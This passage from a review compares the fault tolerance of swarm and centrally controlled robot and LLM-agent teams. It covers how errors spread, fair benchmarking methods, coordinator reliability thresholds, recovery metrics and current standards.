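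Agents that disappear seem to do less harm. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organising teams of 32 agents regained their quality within one round after losing random agents or the best-connected ones. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams coped better with random failures when they had more agents and more links between them.

### Lost messages and shared errors

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents and found that flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. This seems at first to contradict Huang and colleagues' findings.

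But their "flat" team was the sequential chain plus an extra link that carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. The disruption didn't affect this link. When evidence failed to arrive at the last handover, the extra link raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. For faults earlier in the chain, it made a difference of less than one point. The experiment therefore shows the value of a second route, and a hierarchical team with its own second route would probably benefit too.

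Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. In cases with complete records, 76% of the failures that followed partly delivered messages gave no immediate warning. Every failure was visible when the final handover never arrived. Partial failures in robots are similarly hard to detect.

A shared record of messages can help a team or harm it. In Jia and colleagues' tests, it let agents recover missing information. But *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, reports an earlier study's finding that teams with a shared message pool were the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralised teams absorbed local errors. A shared record can presumably give every agent the same wrong information.

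In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information either to one agent or to every agent that received the shared input, in six team structures. False information given to one agent reduced average accuracy by about two to four percentage points, while false information in the shared input reduced it by 16 to 27. In one team with a mesh structure, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. Extra agents give little protection when they all start from the same mistake, just as extra robots don't help when they all have the same bug.

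### Do newer models change the result?

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far out of date, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer models. The later experiments suggest that a better model helps with some faults but not others. When Jia and colleagues inserted false statements into the linear coding team's work, the team still solved 45% of its original tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. With the corrupted judge, the team still solved 71% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more closely.

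A better model also can't use information it never receives. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, and found that changing the model fixed at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the team with the extra link fixed 19% to 27%. The largest model Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate without errors, but its teams' accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

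Kim and colleagues repeated their web-browsing test with three newer models. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 40 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 36 | 40 | 48 | 40 |

Decentralised and centralised teams beat the single agent with all three models, but neither was consistently better. With 100 tasks per result, chance could easily shift each figure by about five points. The regression predicted that the hybrid team would do best every time, but the hybrid team never did. GPT-5.2 gained only three points from working in a team, while the Gemini models, which did worse alone, gained 14.

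## What would a fair comparison measure?

A fair comparison gives a swarm and a centrally controlled team the same job, budget and time, and tests what happens when any part fails, including the coordinator. It reports how much each group gets done and how much of that it loses when parts fail. No published comparison of robot teams seems to do all of this.

### The same budget and equally good designs

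Testers can give both groups the same hardware or hardware of the same total cost. If both have the same robots, drones, sensors and computers, any difference in their scores comes from how each group uses that equipment. A buyer with a fixed budget is more interested in an equal-cost comparison, which shows what each design can do for the money. The cost should include the coordinator, its backup and its radio network, as well as any extra equipment that lets swarm robots work without a coordinator.

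Suppose a central system needs $20,000 of shared equipment and $2,000 for each robot, while swarm robots cost $2,500 each because they need better sensors. A centrally controlled team of ten would then cost as much as 16 swarm robots, and a team of a hundred as much as 88. Leaving out the cost of the shared equipment therefore distorts the comparison most for small teams.

A fair comparison also needs the strongest available version of each system, because the result can depend heavily on the method chosen, as it did in the building-coverage tests of Meriaux and colleagues. A strong central system would have a standby coordinator and replan when robots fail, which the centralised designs in the sweep-coverage trials couldn't do.

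Weak baselines are a particular risk when the same people build all the systems being compared. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) compares a design in which each robot keeps control of its own actions with two alternatives, one of them centralised. The researchers built both alternatives and acknowledge that neither reproduces a published system. Robots in the centralised version must refer every failure to the coordinator, although a real system could easily let a robot try again first.

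Both designs should get the same amount of tuning. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares six ways for robots to divide up places to visit. Three of the methods needed a limit on how many visits a robot could plan ahead, and Lott and Honary chose each limit from the same five options, using 300 trials. They tuned these methods with perfect communication and with a quarter of messages lost, then kept the settings fixed for other kinds of message loss.

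Testers should also choose the score before they start, because different scores can favor different methods. When messages were lost, one of the six methods gave the shortest route for the robot that traveled farthest, which matters for finishing early. Another had the least total travel, which matters for saving energy, though it led by only 0.4%.

### Breaking every part, one fault at a time

The tests should cover the failure of every component: the robots, the coordinator, its backup, the radio network, the positioning system and the chargers. Leaving out the coordinator favours central control. The tests should also include robots that fail only partly, because swarms handle complete shutdowns best and testing only those would favour them.

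Each failure mode needs its own test, because an average can hide the dangerous one. With two faulty robots in Milner's warehouse, the average over the four faults is 34 deliveries, not far below the healthy swarm's 39, but one fault cut deliveries to 15. Testers can then weight the separate results by how often each fault occurs, and test combinations of faults.

The simplest way to test a coordinator is to switch it off. *SWARM+* (2026) describes such a test on a system that distributes computing jobs and has several coordinators for each group of agents. The researchers shut down one coordinator after 60 seconds, and the agents took 0.81 seconds on average to select a job, the same as without the failure. Some jobs being sent to that coordinator may not have finished before the test ended, so selection time alone may miss part of the effect.

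A coordinator that keeps running with wrong information is a harder test than one that stops working. *DynaHMRC* analyses a run in which a centrally planned team failed to find a missing object. The coordinator's wrong information about the task spread to the whole team, and the robots' own observations didn't correct it in time. A standby coordinator with the same data would presumably have made the same mistake.

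### Time, space and number of runs

Testers should compare scores after equal elapsed time. Otherwise a slow design can look robust just because it runs for longer, as the random designs did in the sweep-coverage trials. Plotting scores over time is better still, because which design scores higher may depend on the deadline.

Researchers should also state the robot density, since crowding lowers output, and test several group sizes. Two sizes can't reveal a peak in output, and one design may do better than another in small groups but worse in large ones. Lott and Honary varied both density and group size, using four floor sizes and four densities, which gave teams of one to 24 robots.

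Random variation is easier to handle if both designs face the same layouts and the same failures at the same moments. A layout that happens to be difficult then affects both scores, and much of its effect disappears when the tester subtracts one from the other. If each design's scores have a standard deviation σ and the paired scores have a correlation ρ, the standard error of the average difference after n pairs is

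σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 10 deliveries, the mean difference over 50 pairs of runs has a standard error of 2 deliveries when the paired scores are uncorrelated and 1 when their correlation is 0.75. Pairing then reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the number of runs would. Lott and Honary used the same 500 layouts for every method in each of 25 communication conditions.

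The number of tests grows quickly. Six components with three failure modes each, four group sizes, two designs and 50 runs of each case come to 7,200 runs. That is manageable in simulation (Lott and Honary's main test had 112,500), but real robots would need 1,200 hours at ten minutes a run. A practical compromise is to simulate every case and repeat the most important ones with real robots. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues propose checking swarms in a similar way, with mathematical models, simple and detailed simulations, and real robots.

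### Where the curves cross

Relative losses show how sensitive a design is to a problem, but not which design does more work. Here are invented scores for two designs as their radio gets worse:

| Messages lost | Central score | Central loss | Swarm score | Swarm loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 | 0% |
| 20% | 80 | 20% | 58 | 3% |
| 40% | 50 | 50% | 56 | 7% |
| 60% | 20 | 80% | 52 | 13% |

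The swarm has the smaller relative loss as soon as messages start to go missing. But with 20% of messages lost, the central system still does far more work. An owner needs to know where the swarm overtakes it, which takes five steps to find:

1. Run both designs at the same values of whatever is changing, here the share of messages lost.
2. Subtract the central score from the swarm's score at each value. The differences here are −40, −22, +6 and +32.
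3. Find where the sign changes and draw a straight line between the two points. The curves cross at about 20 + 20 × 22/(22 + 6), or 36% of messages lost.
4. Run more tests near that value, because the real curves may not be straight.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a random sample from the actual runs, allowing repeats, and works out the crossing point again. The middle 95% of the answers give a range.

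If the range is wide, the best conclusion is that the designs are about equal across it. Curves can also cross more than once or not at all, and extending them beyond the tested values would be guesswork.

Thresholds based only on relative losses are common. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026), a review of underwater swarms, gives benchmarks such as losing less than 15% of performance to faults and keeping over 80% of baseline performance with 400 or more nodes. A swarm that falls from 10 deliveries to 9 because of faults would meet the 15% benchmark, while a team that falls from 100 to 80 would fail it despite delivering almost nine times as much.

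### How reliable does the coordinator have to be?

The same comparison works for a coordinator that is sometimes out of action. Let a be the share of the time it works, C the central system's score during that time, and F its score when the coordinator is down. The central system's average score is then

aC + (1 − a)F

If the swarm's score is D, and C is greater than F, the swarm wins only if

a < (D − F)/(C − F)

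With C = 100, D = 60 and F = 0, the threshold is 0.6. A computer in a warehouse that worked only 60% of the time would be remarkably bad, so the swarm would hardly ever win there. In a tunnel, robots could easily be out of contact for more than 40% of the time. (A coordinator counts as working only if the robots can reach it and its orders make sense.)

The swarm's score should include its own bad periods. If it scores 60 for 90% of the time and 10 for the remaining 10%, when someone jams its local links, its average is 55, and the threshold falls to 0.55.

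A fallback changes the result much more. If the robots can switch to swarm behaviour whenever they lose the coordinator, F is 60 and the central system averages 60 + 40a, which is never worse than the swarm. This assumes that the robots switch immediately and that the fallback adds no overhead. If each outage lasts a minute and the robots spend the first 15 seconds waiting for orders, F is 45 and the threshold is 0.27. Switching sooner would help, but robots that switch too soon will also do so during harmless delays.

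Suppose the robots switch immediately, but a central system with a fallback costs more, so the same budget buys a tenth fewer robots. If both of its scores fall by a tenth, C is 90 and F is 54, and the swarm scores higher if the coordinator works less than 17% of the time. The fallback is still well worth its price in most places, but the central system is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the swarm.

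Some fallbacks do more to protect the robots than to maintain their task score. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025), robots that get no reply from the central computer by a deadline return to the charging station along the last route it approved. They stagger their returns so that no two need the charger at once. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), by contrast, a robot that loses contact with the joint planner keeps tracking targets using only its own equipment, and shares what it has learned about danger zones when contact returns.

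### What the average hides

At the threshold of 0.6, the central system without a fallback and the swarm have the same average score, but the swarm scores 60 on every mission, while the central system might score 100 on 600 missions out of a thousand and zero on the other 400. A parcel company might accept that many failures, but a rescue service probably wouldn't.

Testers can measure each design's worst case by reporting its lowest average score under any single fault and the average of its worst 5% of runs. The single worst run is less useful because it tends to get worse as the number of runs grows. Rare disasters take many runs to find. If none of 50 runs ends in total loss, the true rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without one.

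Safety should be measured separately from task performance, for example by counting collisions and lost robots. When a coordinator fails, a warehouse robot that stops and a drone that falls both deliver nothing, but only the drone is likely to hurt someone.

Averages also leave out how long a team takes to recover. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) compares a system's actual performance over time with a reference curve for the same period without a disruption. Suppose a fault hits two groups of delivery robots during a one-hour test:

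| | Central system | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deliveries per minute | 10 | 6 |
| Deliveries per minute after the fault | 0 | 4 |
| Time until back to normal | 5 min | 15 min |
| Deliveries lost | 50 | 30 |
| Deliveries in the hour | 550 | 330 |

Both groups lose a twelfth of their usual output, so they would get the same relative score for the hour. The swarm has the milder drop, but the central system recovers sooner and delivers far more.

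The recovery time depends on what counts as recovered. *RESMETRIC* (2025), a software package for this kind of analysis, marks the times when performance drops below a threshold, rises back above it and settles. If the owner needs five deliveries a minute, the central system falls short for 5 minutes and the swarm for 15. The swarm never falls short if three a minute are enough, but it falls short for the whole hour if the owner needs seven. Testers should state the threshold and use the same one for both designs.

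Some groups never fully recover from a disturbance. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measures the time from the lowest score after a disturbance to the highest score reached later. This gives a recovery time even for a group that returns to only half its normal output, so the paper also reports the highest score. If testers instead count a group as recovered once it reaches a fixed threshold, they should also report the share of runs that never reached it. Leaving out those failures can make a design seem to recover faster than it does.

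The speed of the decline can matter too, because a slow decline gives people a chance to step in. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) includes the time to collapse among its measures, and a longer time is better. If a run contains several faults, each needs its own time window, as in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024), so that a quick recovery from one fault doesn't hide a slow recovery from another.

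### What recent benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks from 2026 follow some of these rules. Lott and Honary's benchmark is probably the most careful about pairing, density and uncertainty, but all six of its methods are decentralised and none of its robots break down. Its collision-prevention messages also get through every time, even when other radio messages don't.

*AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), a benchmark for robots that form temporary teams to make products, includes a central method and reports it separately to show what robots can produce with global information. This makes sense as a reference point, but it doesn't compare two designs given the same resources.

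*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* compares decentralised and central designs under the same random events and failure timing. Each design ran 20 times in each of five scenarios. The researchers made the robots' moving parts less reliable, but the coordinator never failed and no messages were lost. All the tests used four robots, so they provide no evidence about scalability.

### What standards and regulators require

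Formal standards barely address this question. On 14 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO 21423, which specifies how industrial mobile robots, fleet management software, and equipment such as lifts should communicate. It contains no safety or navigation requirements. It could make fair tests cheaper if it lets testers run the same robots under different control software.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* (2021) is closer to a performance test. It measures completion time, path length, speed and the share of runs without collisions, and requires repeated runs. But it tests one vehicle at a time and leaves fleets to possible future standards. ASTM (2024) began work in October 2024 on extending its tests to fleets, but doesn't seem to have published a resulting standard yet.

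Aviation rules are stricter about failures. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Rotary Wing Swarm Operations* (2022), which the authority still listed as current in June 2026, requires operators to identify all single points of failure and known failure modes, and to explain how they deal with each. Operators must also describe how the drones coordinate and avoid one another, and state the conditions for aborting the flight. Someone at the site must be able to decide quickly whether to abort.

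These rules cover two of the hardest parts of a fair test, but they are meant to approve one operation, not to compare designs. They require no performance score and apply only to rotary-wing drones within sight of the pilot. They also define a swarm as any group of drones under collective control, which includes centrally controlled light shows. Because the rules require a working link between a command unit and the drones, a swarm's ability to operate without that link would probably matter little.

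The European Union has no specific directives for drone swarms, according to *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms* in the trade magazine Drones. Operators have to make their own safety case under SORA 2.5, a general method for assessing the risks of drone flights.

Researchers have proposed guidance designed for swarms. *AERoS* (2023) sets out a process for showing that behaviour arising from many robots' interactions is safe, using a swarm that runs a public cloakroom as its example. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) builds on ten questions about a swarm's safety. Three are about individual robots, such as whether someone could hack one, and seven are about the whole swarm, such as whether its collective behaviour could cause harm even if no single robot would. The questions are a good guide to what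 could go wrong, but they don't set a number of runs or an acceptable loss.

The same paper repeats the claim that a swarm's robustness "comes for free", twelve years after Winfield and Bjerknes warned against assuming this. It adds that a swarm has no common-mode failure point, but a bug in the robots' shared software would be one. Testers who accepted either claim might not test for the partial failures and shared faults that harm swarms most.
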